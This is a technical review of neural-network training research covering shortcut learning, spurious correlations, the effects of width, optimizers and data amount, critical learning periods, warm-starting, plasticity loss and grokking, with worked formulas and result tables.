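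In the first phase, training gives the shortcut's weights the right signs. The outputs are near zero, so every example counts about equally. Each step changes a unit's weight on the shortcut, w₃, by about η a(½ − λ), where a is the unit's outgoing weight. This moves w₃ toward the sign of a. At the start, w₃ is typically smaller than a by a factor of √d, so a w₃ with the wrong sign soon crosses zero. Training therefore corrects unlucky initial signs, but it also makes every unit push the output toward x₃.

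Once the signs match, a also grows, by about η w₃(½ − λ) per step. Each weight then speeds up the other's growth, so the shortcut grows exponentially. The weights that detect the XOR pattern also grow exponentially, but their head start is smaller by a factor of √d, which is 100 for inputs with 10,000 signs. By the end of this phase, the network's answer to almost any input is x₃.

The last phase takes up most of training. The margin is now about +γ on majority examples and −γ on minority ones. The shortcut grows at a rate proportional to

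(1 − λ)ψ(−γ) − λψ(γ),

because the majority pushes its weight up and the minority pushes it down. As γ rises, the majority's push shrinks exponentially. The XOR pattern could in principle learn from both groups, but the majority no longer produces much gradient and the minority is small.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as the inputs get longer, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. The result describes the network after as many steps as it would need to learn XOR by itself, and does not cover longer training. It holds for widths from slightly more than a power of log d up to a power of d. Four units can compute XOR exactly, so even many spare units do not prevent the network from relying on the shortcut over this period.

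### How long the minority needs

The outcome can change if the minority is a fixed share of the data. The shortcut then stops growing when the two groups' pushes balance, which happens at the margin

γ* = log((1 − λ)/λ).

At that point the majority and the minority each have a weight of λ(1 − λ) in the gradient. They push the shortcut in opposite directions, but both push the network toward the XOR pattern, with a combined weight of 2λ(1 − λ).

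LaBonte and Muthukumar use this to estimate when the XOR signal overtakes the shortcut. They consider a single neuron in which the outgoing weight and the shortcut weight have both settled at √γ*. The signal starts at a small size s and grows exponentially at rate 2λ(1 − λ)γ*, so it catches up at

τ* = log(√γ*/s) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ*),

where τ is again the number of steps times the learning rate. For s = 0.01, the formula gives:

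| Minority share λ | Margin γ* where the shortcut settles | Growth rate of the signal | Crossing time τ* | Steps at a learning rate of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.396 | 12.6 | 253 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.091 | 59.0 | 1,180 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.014 | 404 | 8,070 |

This idealization considers a single neuron and ignores the signal's own effect on the margins, which is negligible until shortly before the crossing. LaBonte and Muthukumar leave the analysis of a whole network for future work.

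Width doesn't appear in the formula, but a wider network is more likely to contain a unit that starts with a stronger signal. The formula suggests that this would help only a little. Doubling the starting signal s would save 1.8 units of time at λ = 0.1 and 7.6 at λ = 0.01, while raising the minority share from 1% to 10% would save 46.

In simulations with 100 signs and ten units, the network did learn XOR when λ was large enough. The shortcut weights grew and then shrank, and several units learned the signal around step 500. The units split into two groups, one responding to the signal and the other to the shortcut. With a larger minority, more units responded to the signal, but the network never fully unlearned the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar did not vary the width to test whether extra units made this split easier.

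The division may be less clear in deep networks. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared how skewed and clean training data affected each layer of image classifiers, and found that shortcut learning occurred throughout the network. Shallow layers contributed mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and deep layers mostly by losing the core feature.

### Wider networks and minority groups

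In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that wider networks did worse on examples where the shortcut is wrong. This is the opposite of what we would expect if spare units helped a network overcome shortcuts. They divided each dataset into groups by label and shortcut and measured the worst-group error, the highest error rate in any group. They also gave rare groups more weight in the loss, so that every group counted equally.

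In an experiment on the CelebA hair task, the width of a ten-layer ResNet ranged from 1 to 96. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of the worst group's training images and 25.6% of its new images. As width increased, worst-group error fell to zero on the training images but rose above 60% on new ones, even though average error fell.

They saw the same trend on Waterbirds, where the task is to tell water birds from land birds and the background is a shortcut. They passed the output of a fixed pretrained network through a layer of random features and trained only a classifier on top. The worst-group error was 26.6% with 90 random features, but never below 42.4% with enough features to fit every training image. Because training could not change the features, only the CelebA experiment tests whether a wide network would replace a bad feature.

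Sagawa and colleagues explain the result by how many examples each solution has to memorize. For example, a training set might have 3,000 examples, 300 of them in the minority, and a core feature noisy enough to give the wrong answer for 20% of the full set. A network that uses the core feature then has to memorize about 600 examples, while one that uses the shortcut has to memorize only the 300 in the minority. Memorizing an example takes extra weight, and gradient descent tends toward solutions with small total weight, so it favors the shortcut. A narrow network can't memorize enough of the minority examples, so when they are weighted heavily in the loss, it does better by using the core feature.

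Giving the minority more weight stops working in a wide model, at least in the linear analysis by Sagawa and colleagues, because once a model can fit every example, training converges to the same solution however the examples are weighted. Removing majority examples does work. If only 300 majority examples remain alongside the 300 minority ones, the core feature gives the wrong label for about 120 examples, while the shortcut still gives the wrong label for 300. When Sagawa and colleagues balanced the groups this way, extra width reduced the worst-group error. On CelebA, a wide network trained on 3.4% of the images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best network trained on all of them.

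Simulations supported the account. Extra width hurt the minority only when the majority was large enough and the shortcut was no noisier than the core feature. When the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise, wide models performed best.

Sagawa and colleagues found poor worst-group results at every network size under ordinary training, in which every example counts equally. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) examined this case in more detail, varying width and depth separately. Its tests included Waterbirds, two tasks on CelebA, and MultiNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. Larger networks never did clearly worse on the worst group. Larger pretrained networks did steadily better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, but not on CelebA. Extra width made no clear difference when training started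 from random weights.

Of these experiments, the ones on networks trained from random weights come closest to testing the hypothesis directly, and their results do not support it. Larger pretrained networks may do better simply because they begin with better features. Pham and colleagues report errors averaged over the last ten passes through the data, which cannot show whether any network relied on a shortcut earlier in training and then stopped.

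The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. When the loss gives extra weight to rare groups, a narrow network has to use the core feature, and width removes that constraint, which ordinary training doesn't impose in the first place. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, also found that the effect of model size depends on the training method. When they fine-tuned pretrained image and language models of several sizes, larger models generally did better on the worst group, but only with a suitable way of balancing the classes.

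Which method worked better depended on the dataset. On CelebA, showing the rarer class more often made worst-group accuracy collapse during long training runs, probably because the network saw the few blond men so often that it memorized them. Discarding images of the more common class worked better. On Waterbirds, discarding images lowered worst-group accuracy because it removed some of the few land birds photographed over water.

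*How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) likewise concludes that extra parameters generally help the worst group or do it no harm under ordinary training. Results were more mixed in its classification experiment, where the majority and the minority each followed their own linear rule. Extra parameters always helped the majority, but they helped the minority only if the two rules pointed in broadly similar directions, and harmed it if the rules pointed in broadly opposite directions.

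### What infinite width leaves behind

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, show why adding width might make so little difference under ordinary training. They start with ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on the squared weights. Suppose the target equals a core feature and a shortcut feature has a correlation of 0.9 with it. With plenty of data and no penalty, the model learns the correct weights, 1 for the core feature and 0 for the shortcut. With a penalty of 0.1, the weights become 0.725 and 0.225. Splitting the weight between two correlated features reduces the sum of squares, so the penalty makes the model depend on the shortcut.

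They then consider a wide network whose m hidden units keep their random features, so that only the outgoing weights train. They prove that when m is much larger than the number of examples n, its predictions match those of ridge regression on the raw inputs with the penalty

(D/μ²)(ν²/n + r/m).

Here D is the number of input components and r is any penalty the developer adds. The numbers μ and ν measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the activation function. As the network gets wider, r/m goes to zero but ν²/n does not. Even an infinitely wide network with no explicit penalty behaves as if it had one, so it still depends partly on the shortcut.

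In one of Bombari and Mondelli's tests, with 800 input components and 2,000 examples, a standard S-shaped activation function gave an effective penalty of about 0.05. A nearly linear one gave about 0.005 and almost no reliance on the shortcut. The shape of the activation function therefore still mattered at widths where adding more width did not. The theorem assumes fixed hidden features, so it describes lazy training and doesn't cover networks that learn features. Bombari and Mondelli also trained both layers of a wide network on colored digits and on photographs of boats and trucks, where the background was the shortcut. The network still relied on the shortcut with almost no explicit penalty.

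Laziness also makes the earlier experiments harder to interpret. Sagawa and colleagues ran their width experiment before μP existed, and Pham and colleagues kept their training settings the same within each series. Without a correction for width, the wider networks in both studies may also have been lazier. A cleaner test would vary the width while holding the amount of feature change constant.

Recent evidence on model size also comes from models that differ in more than size. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied images in which fine texture identifies the class, such as tissue samples and fabrics. Models with 2.5 million to 25.6 million parameters and different architectures relied mainly on smooth variations like shading, although the fine detail was more predictive. Some large pretrained models avoided this shortcut. Filtering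 the smooth variations out of the images made small models up to 10 percentage points more accurate on ordinary test images, and in some cases more accurate than the large ones.

### Optimizers can reverse the result

At a fixed width, the choice of optimizer can determine which feature a network relies on. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared Adam with gradient descent on clustered data. Gradient descent learned a straight boundary with a poor margin, while Adam learned a bent boundary closer to the optimal one. The paper also reports that networks trained with Adam were more robust to spurious features. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) attributes similar robustness to a large learning rate.

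Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, show that this advantage depends on the data. Muon is an optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix by the same amount in every direction where the gradient is not zero. In a two-layer linear network, gradient descent learns features one at a time, and a feature of strength s takes time proportional to 1/s. A simplified version of Muon learns all features at the same speed, so each takes time proportional to √s. If two features have strengths 9 and 1, the weaker one takes nine times as long as the stronger with gradient descent, but only a third as long with the simplified Muon.

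Muon keeps a strong shortcut from holding back a weaker core feature, but it also speeds up the learning of weak shortcuts. Researchers tested both effects by adding one pixel to each MNIST image, in a position that revealed the digit, and measuring accuracy on images without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon because it learned the digit's shape first and relied on it alone for much longer. When the pixel was bright enough, SGD favored the pixel and Muon reached the higher peak. Because these are peak accuracies, a developer would have to stop training at the right moment to benefit.

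In a separate test, the researchers put the pixel where it indicated the wrong digit. The network trained with SGD followed the shape more often, and the one trained with Muon followed the pixel more often, although both were trained on the same data. A comparison of networks with different widths could therefore give a different result under another optimizer.

### More data can favor a different feature

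Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that the amount of data also decides which feature a network uses. They treat learning as compression. To transmit the labels of N examples, one first has to describe a model and then correct its mistakes, so the total cost is

(bits to describe the model) + N × (extra bits per example).

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and requires 0.5 extra bits per example, while the core feature takes 1,000 bits and requires 0.1. The shortcut needs fewer total bits up to 2,250 examples, and the core feature needs fewer beyond that. Now suppose a more complicated feature takes 10,000 bits and requires no extra bits per example, for instance because it identifies where each example came from. It needs the fewest total bits beyond 90,000 examples, even if it fails in new settings. In that case,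 more data would first make the model more reliable and then less so.

Marty and colleagues tested this with digits that had a misleading color or a watermark. With little data, networks relied on the color, and with more they switched to the shape of the digit. In the watermark experiment, networks used the shape at intermediate amounts of data and then switched to the watermarks, which took longer to learn because there were many patterns. When the researchers varied how predictive the features were and how many watermarks there were, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change.

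This need not conflict with the finding by Sagawa and colleagues that wide networks do better on minority groups after most of the data is removed. They removed only majority examples, which raised the minority's share, while Marty and colleagues changed the total amount of data. Marty and colleagues also trained a new network from random weights for each dataset size, so the switch from color to shape was a difference between networks, and no single network had to unlearn a shortcut.

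## Can a network recover from a bad first stretch of training?

A more direct way to study unlearning is to start training a single network on poor data, correct the data partway through, and keep training. If the network ends up worse than one that was trained on good data throughout, some effect of the first stretch has survived.

### Starting with blurred images

A temporary problem early in life can permanently harm an animal. A kitten with one eye covered early in development, for example, may never see well through that eye. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) tested whether something similar happens in neural networks. They shrank the CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged them again, which removed the fine detail. They then trained a convolutional network on these blurred images for some number of epochs (passes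 through the data), followed by another 160 epochs on the sharp images.

If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network ended up far less accurate, with as much as three times the error rate of a network trained only on sharp images. The researchers also blurred the images for 40 epochs at different points in training. The harm peaked at around epoch 30, while accuracy was still rising quickly, and later blur had little or no effect. They call the sensitive phase a critical learning period.

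Other kinds of bad data were less harmful. The network recovered quickly after training on upside-down images or with the class labels swapped, and replacing the images with random noise did less damage than blurring them. Noise contains no information about the photographs, whereas training on blurred images favors features that ignore fine detail. When the blur ended too late, the filters in the network's first layer stayed smooth, and the network never learned to detect fine patterns.

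To explain this, Achille and colleagues measured how strongly the network's predictions depend on its weights. A small change δ in the weights changes the predicted probabilities by an amount roughly proportional to δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix. Its overall size is

tr(F) = average of ‖∇ log p(y|x)‖²,

where p(y|x) is the probability the network gives to label y for image x, and the labels come from the network's own predictions. This quantity rose quickly in the early epochs and fell once accuracy leveled off, and the network's sensitivity to blur followed almost the same curve. Blur also moved information from the middle layers to the top ones. The layers could partly reverse this if the blur ended early, but not if it ended late. The researchers conclude that the network loses its ability to reorganize. The evidence is a correlation, though, and the learning rate was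 falling throughout these runs.

### Competition in a linear network

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, reproduced the effect without ReLUs, which rules out inactive units as a necessary cause. Their first model has two pathways, a and b, like two eyes. Each is a chain of D linear layers, and the network adds their outputs. Suppose the target contains a feature of strength S, and the pathways currently supply k_a and k_b of it. If the layers within each pathway start with equal weights, k_a grows at a rate proportional to

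D k_a^(2 − 2/D) (S − k_a − k_b),

and k_b follows the same rule. Both pathways respond to the same remaining error, so whatever one learns reduces what is left for the other. With one layer, the exponent is zero and both grow at the same speed. With two, each grows in proportion to its current strength, so the ratio between them stays fixed. With three or more, the stronger pathway pulls further ahead.

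To see how much depth matters, suppose we block pathway b for a while at the start, which leaves k_a at 0.1 and k_b at 0.01, and then let both train until they reach S = 10. The equations give:

| Layers in each pathway | Final strength of a | Final strength of b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.045 | 4.955 |
| 2 | 9.09 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 9.96 | 0.04 |

In simulations of a four-layer network, blocking one of its two pathways for the first 150 epochs left the other to learn every feature, while blocking it late in training had no effect. The network's outputs were equally good in both cases, because the unblocked pathway supplied whatever the blocked one did not.

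In a second model, early training did harm later learning. The task is to fill in the missing entries of a 100 × 100 table of numbers that combines only five underlying patterns. The network represents the table as a product of D matrices, one per layer. Kleinman and colleagues first trained it on a different table with ten patterns, then on the five-pattern one. Long training on the first table made the two-layer network worse at filling in the second, and the three-layer network worse still. The one-layer network was unaffected, but only because it could never fill in missing entries. From a fresh start, its error was 0.795, compared with 0.0001 for the three-layer network, so the deeper networks had more room to get worse.

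Every layer in this model had 100 units, although five would have been enough to represent the final table. The extra width did not prevent the damage when only 2,000 of the 10,000 entries were visible. The damage disappeared when 3,000 or more were visible, because fewer solutions could fit them all.

### Warm-starting

The early data can also be too scarce, even if each example is fine. Developers often receive new data after training a model and would like to continue from the existing weights, which is called warm-starting. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained classifiers on half of their training images until they converged, and then on all of them. For comparison, they trained others on all the images from random weights. Accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images, in percent, was:

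| Model and optimizer | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 56.2 | 51.7 |
| ResNet-18, Adam | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| Three-layer network, Adam | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| Logistic regression, SGD | 40.5 | 39.6 |

The warm-started networks fit their training images as well as networks trained from scratch, but they did worse on new images. A few epochs on half the data were enough to cause this. Logistic regression, whose loss has no bad local minima, was barely affected.

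Ash and Adams found that the new images produced much larger gradients than the old ones, which the network already fit. Their remedy, shrink-and-perturb, reduces this imbalance each time new data arrive:

1. Multiply every weight by a number λ between 0 and 1.
2. Add a little noise, taken from the weights of a freshly initialized network scaled down to a small size.
3. Train on the old and new data together.

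In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases or normalization, step 1 multiplies every output by λ^L. This preserves the ranking of the classes but makes the predicted probabilities less extreme, so the old examples contribute noticeably to the gradient again. Suppose a three-layer network with two classes has a margin of 5 on an old example and −1 on a new one. With the logistic loss, the new example has about 110 times as much weight in the gradient as the old one. After shrinking with λ = 0.6, the margins are 1.08 and −0.22, and the new example has only about twice as much weight.

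When CIFAR-10 images arrived 1,000 at a time, shrink-and-perturb with λ = 0.6 matched the accuracy of a fresh start and trained much faster. This is evidence against the idea that the network has to erase its early features, since shrinking mostly preserves what the network has learned and mainly restores the errors that drive further learning. But shrinking only the last layer did not solve the problem, and neither did ordinary weight decay.

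### Restarting the learning rate

Both lines of research seemed to show lasting damage, but the networks' training steps may have been too small to undo it. In the main experiment by Achille and colleagues, the learning rate fell by 3% every epoch, so after 100 epochs of blurred images it was about 5% of its starting value. The network then trained on sharp images for 160 epochs, but its steps were much smaller than the early steps of a network trained on sharp images from the start.

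Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, tested this by repeating both experiments with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. When the bad stretch ended, Pawlak reset the learning rate to its original value of 0.1. This closed the whole gap for networks that had started on only 1,000 images, and most of it for those that had started on blurred images. Higher restart rates gave better final accuracy. Restarting at 0.001 after only 20 or 40 epochs did worse than keeping the schedule, because the scheduled rate was still above 0.001.

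Achille and colleagues had ruled out the learning rate schedule as the explanation because the critical period also appeared at a constant learning rate. But they set that rate to 0.001, one-fiftieth of the starting rate in their main experiment. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reports similar critical periods at a constant rate of 0.0005. These controls show that the damage doesn't require a falling learning rate, but they don't show that it would persist at a large one.

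The warm-starting results have the same weakness. The table above comes from runs at a constant learning rate of 0.001, which Ash and Adams describe as the smallest rate in a standard ResNet schedule. When they tried rates up to 0.1 and different batch sizes, some warm-started networks did as well as fresh ones, but these took about as long to train, and their final weights correlated little with those from the first round. *A study on the plasticity of neural networks* (Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) also reports that a tenfold higher rate in the second round removed much of the gap.

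Learning rate probably accounts for most of the lasting damage in these image classifiers. It explains less of the damage in the linear networks, where Kleinman and colleagues used a constant rate and equations that assume infinitely small steps. Pawlak also found a kind of damage that restarts did less to repair. When only some classes had corrupted images at first, the final network often mistook examples of the clean classes for examples of the initially corrupted ones, even though overall accuracy remained high.

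A restart may also fail if the weights have grown in the meantime. Many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale their inputs so that multiplying the preceding weights by a constant doesn't change the layer's output. The effect of a training step then depends on its size relative to the size of the weights. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) express this as an effective learning rate, which is η/‖θ‖² for SGD and η/‖θ‖ for optimizers like Adam. If the weights double in size, SGD's effective rate falls to a quarter of its earlier value.

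Rescaling the weights to their original size throughout training, and raising the learning rate again when the rest of the data arrived, let networks that had started on 10% or 50% of CIFAR-10 do as well as networks that had all of it from the start. Raising the learning rate without rescaling the weights worked less well, and the internal features changed less even though the updates were about as large. Pawlak's networks did not need rescaling, possibly because weight decay already kept their weights from growing much.

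Lyle and colleagues also trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 117, using a fifth of all possible pairs. It memorized the training pairs almost immediately but failed on the rest. Even after several hundred thousand steps, raising the learning rate to 0.01 changed its features substantially and led to correct answers on new pairs, while raising it to 0.001 did neither. Changing the features was not always enough. After the researchers added a normalization layer, the network generalized only when they also kept that layer's scale from making the attention too sharp.

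### What a large learning rate learns first

The learning rate also affects which features there are to unlearn. *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* (Li, Wei and Ma, 2020) analyzes data with two kinds of patterns. The first is noisy, so learning it takes many examples, but a linear model can fit it. The second has very little noise but requires a nonlinear function. A fifth of the examples contain only the first pattern, a fifth contain only the second, and the rest contain both.

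With a small learning rate, a wide two-layer network quickly learns the clean nonlinear pattern. This removes most of the error on every example that contains it, so the network learns the noisy pattern almost entirely from the remaining 20% of examples. With a large rate, random variation in the updates keeps switching units on and off, which disrupts the precise arrangement needed for the nonlinear pattern. The network therefore learns the noisy pattern first, from all the examples that contain it, which make up 80% of the data. It then learns the nonlinear pattern when the rate drops. The theorem covers networks with fixed outgoing weights and Gaussian noise added to each update.

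In one experiment, researchers marked most CIFAR-10 training images with a small patch that revealed the class. About 20% of the training images had no patch, 16% showed only a patch, and 64% showed a patch on the original image. A network trained with a small learning rate learned the patch immediately and reached about 70% accuracy on clean images, compared with about 83% for a network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 at the same rate. This is another case of gradient starvation. A network with a large initial rate did not learn the patch until the rate dropped.

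A large early learning rate can therefore keep a network from relying on a shortcut too soon, while a late restart can help it replace features it already has. But a restart may remove good features along with bad ones.

### Loss of plasticity

A long series of changing tasks can make a network worse at learning anything new, even if none of the data are bad. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, which differs from forgetting, where performance drops on old tasks. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) trained one network on 2,000 tasks in a row, each to tell two ImageNet classes apart. The tasks did not get harder, but accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77%, about the level of a linear model.

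*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports that a network that received the classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time ended up 5% less accurate than one retrained from scratch. The incrementally trained network had weight decay and a learning-rate schedule, but these standard techniques did not prevent the gap.

Researchers have proposed several causes:

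- **Inactive units.** In a network that learned 800 versions of MNIST, each with the pixels rearranged differently, up to 25% of the units became inactive and so stopped learning.
- **Growing weights.** Larger weights lower the effective learning rate in normalized networks, and can also make training unstable.
- **Changes in curvature.** *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) found that older networks reduced the loss on new tasks more slowly, but did not get stuck at a high loss, and linked this to a sharper loss landscape. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) instead blames a fall in the number of directions along which the loss curves.

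None of these explanations covers every case. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that resetting parts of a network worked better than an optimizer designed to avoid sharp regions of the loss, even though the resets led to much higher curvature.

How quickly the training data changes may also matter. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that networks lose less plasticity when tasks change gradually. But when Berariu and colleagues moved gradually from part of CIFAR-10 to all of it, the warm-start gap remained.

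Dohare and colleagues maintained plasticity with continual backpropagation, which gives a small fraction of the least-used units new random weights at each step. This suggests that a network can run out of useful spare units even if it started with plenty. As in the unit-splitting analysis, inactive units do not help the network escape a bad configuration.

Early experience can be especially harmful in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from the results of its own actions, because a program that acts badly at first also collects poor data. Researchers call it primacy bias when early data leave a program learning less well than if it had started fresh. In one of Dohare and colleagues' experiments, a simulated ant got better at walking for about 3 million training steps, then got worse until it failed every time, although its surroundings hadn't changed. By then, most of its network's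 units had become inactive.

Lyle and colleagues repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate while training programs to play Atari games. This often helped when the programs trained heavily on each new piece of experience, but it made training unstable in some games. Stopping after ten cycles and continuing at a low learning rate gave large and consistent improvements.

### What happens when width varies

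There is little evidence on whether width helps networks recover. Achille and colleagues found that blur did more harm in deeper networks, but did not vary width separately, and Pawlak used a single architecture. In the closest test, Berariu and colleagues repeated the warm-starting experiment with ResNets of various widths and depths. A significant gap remained even in very wide and deep ones. They had to reset the top part of a ResNet-18 to random weights to close the gap in that network. They did not report whether wide networks recover more easily when the learning rate is restarted.

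Width seems to slow the loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues trained networks with 100, 1,000, 2,000 and 10,000 units per layer on rearranged MNIST images. The narrowest networks lost the most plasticity, but even the widest lost some. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* also found that extra width or depth only delayed the loss.

The largest test of model size uses language models, but it changes width and depth together. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting word embeddings, on eight languages in rotation. After each rotation, they trained a copy on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell. At first, training on other languages usually helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but eventually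 every model began to learn it more slowly. The number of five-billion-token training blocks before this happened was roughly

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83,

where P is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger could therefore train on almost seven times as much text before its plasticity began to fall. If its training data also grew tenfold, it would be closer to that point than the smaller model. The three models they also trained on a constant mixture of the languages lost plasticity too, so sudden changes of task were not necessary. Inactive units, larger weights and abnormal attention patterns often became more common, but none of them consistently matched the decline.

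Preserving plasticity is also different from removing old features. For a network with bad early features, some forgetting would be useful. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) reports that, in a simple network, greater width reduced forgetting when training was lazy and increased it when features changed substantially. The increase fits the idea that width helps networks replace what they learned first, but forgetting was measured as lost performance on an earlier task, and the network had no bad features to remove.

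## Is early structure erased or left in place?

As the X-ray example showed, researchers can't tell from accuracy alone whether training erased a feature or left it in place. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about whole networks, which can do equally well on their training data while computing their answers in essentially different ways. Researchers therefore use four tests in which they inspect the network's internals or change the network.

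### Four tests for leftover structure

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations (the outputs of its units). If a probe can predict from the X-ray network's activations whether an image has the scanner mark, the network still encodes the mark, but it may not use this information.

Ablation tests whether the network depends on particular units, but a drop in performance doesn't prove that those units are useful. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) describes how a structure could become vestigial while other units still cancel its effects. Deleting it would upset that balance and harm performance, even though the network gains nothing from having it.

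A third test is to retrain the network on the lost behavior and count the steps until it returns. Interpreting the count requires a control network that never had the behavior, since some behaviors are quick to learn from scratch. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) applied this test to language models trained to forget certain data. Some models regained their lost accuracy after retraining and others never did. Ordinary task scores were not enough to distinguish the two groups.

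The fourth test compares two networks by mixing their weights in varying proportions and measuring the loss along the straight line between them. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, conjecture that if the loss rises along this line, even after reordering the units to match, the networks rely on different properties of the input. They prove this only for a simplified one-layer case, but their experiments on image classifiers support it. Flat loss along the line doesn't prove that two networks work the same way. A curved path of low loss is even weaker evidence, because with enough overparameterization such a path exists between any two solutions.

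### Memorized answers that disappear

The clearest case of erasure is grokking, a delayed jump in accuracy on new examples. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 epochs.

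The researchers worked out the final algorithm from the weights. The network represents each number as an angle, adds the angles, and scores every possible answer c with a sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

Each term equals 1 when c is correct. The network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single value of k would separate the answers poorly, since with k = 14 an answer off by 8 still scores 0.998. If the five terms count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer off by 8 scores 1.4.

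Memorized answers do not concentrate on these five frequencies, so Nanda and colleagues could track the two solutions separately. Deleting the five frequencies from the output shows how much the network relies on the algorithm. Keeping only those frequencies shows how well the algorithm works alone. Training had three phases:

| Epochs | Phase | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorization | The network fit the training pairs without using the five frequencies |
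| 1,400 to 9,400 | Circuit formation | Its answers on the training pairs came to depend on the five frequencies, but loss on new pairs stayed high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Cleanup | The remaining memorized components shrank, and loss on new pairs suddenly fell |

The algorithm had formed well before the network gave correct answers on new pairs. In the finished network, deleting everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the remnants of the other components were slightly harmful.

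Nanda and colleagues attribute the cleanup to weight decay. Once the algorithm fits the training pairs, the errors are too small to produce much gradient, but weight decay keeps shrinking every weight. At their settings, a weight with no gradient loses 0.1% of its size per step, so about 1% of it would remain after the 4,600-step cleanup phase. The algorithm's weights shrink too, but this raises the loss, and the resulting gradient restores them. *Omnigrok* (2022) accordingly predicts that the time to generalize is inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay. The prediction fails at the extremes, because very strong decay disrupts training and networks with very weak decay generalize sooner than predicted.

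Weight decay favors the algorithm because, as *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) argues, a general solution tends to need smaller weights than memorization when the dataset is large. In the earlier ridge regression example, splitting the weight between the core feature and a shortcut reduced the penalty, but splitting doesn't help in a two-layer network, where a unit's output is a product of two weights, aw. For an output of size o, the penalty a² + w² is smallest when both weights are √o, which makes it 2o. Because this minimum is proportional to the output, dividing the output between two solutions doesn't reduce the penalty, and weight decay favors moving all of the output to the solution with the lower penalty for the same output.

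The improvement may not last. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) trained two models for much longer and found that their accuracy on new examples eventually dropped substantially.

### Replacement without weight decay

Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or some other form of regularization, but other networks grok without it. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on modular addition using plain gradient descent without weight decay, and it grokked while its weights grew. They explain that training starts out lazy and the network generalizes later, when its features change.

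One analysis of delayed generalization used a network whose units respond to h = w·x with h + (ε/2)h², where ε is small. The target was ½(β·x)², for a fixed direction β. The network's initial features are almost linear, and no linear function matches this target. With D input components, a network with fixed features needs on the order of D² examples to learn the target, while one that learns features can do so with about D. With a number of examples between these two amounts, the network can fit the training data long before it generalizes.

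In one experiment, the network first learned to rely on a linear function that made its predictions on new inputs worse. Further training gradually removed the linear part as the units turned toward β, without any penalty on the weights.

Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay in grokking by multiplying the network's output by a constant. A large constant made training lazier and lengthened the delay, while a small one eliminated grokking, including in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. Greater width also makes training lazier under the usual scaling, so it could delay the replacement of early features unless developers compensate.

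They also found that networks whose initial features suited the task less well could end with lower loss on new examples, because they had to learn better features. But with very unsuitable initial features and the same amount of data, a network never generalized.

The role of weight decay remains unsettled. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) suggests that it triggers or speeds up the move from lazy training to feature learning, which would explain why it often helps but isn't always necessary. Lyle and colleagues consider the causal link between weight size and delayed generalization unclear.

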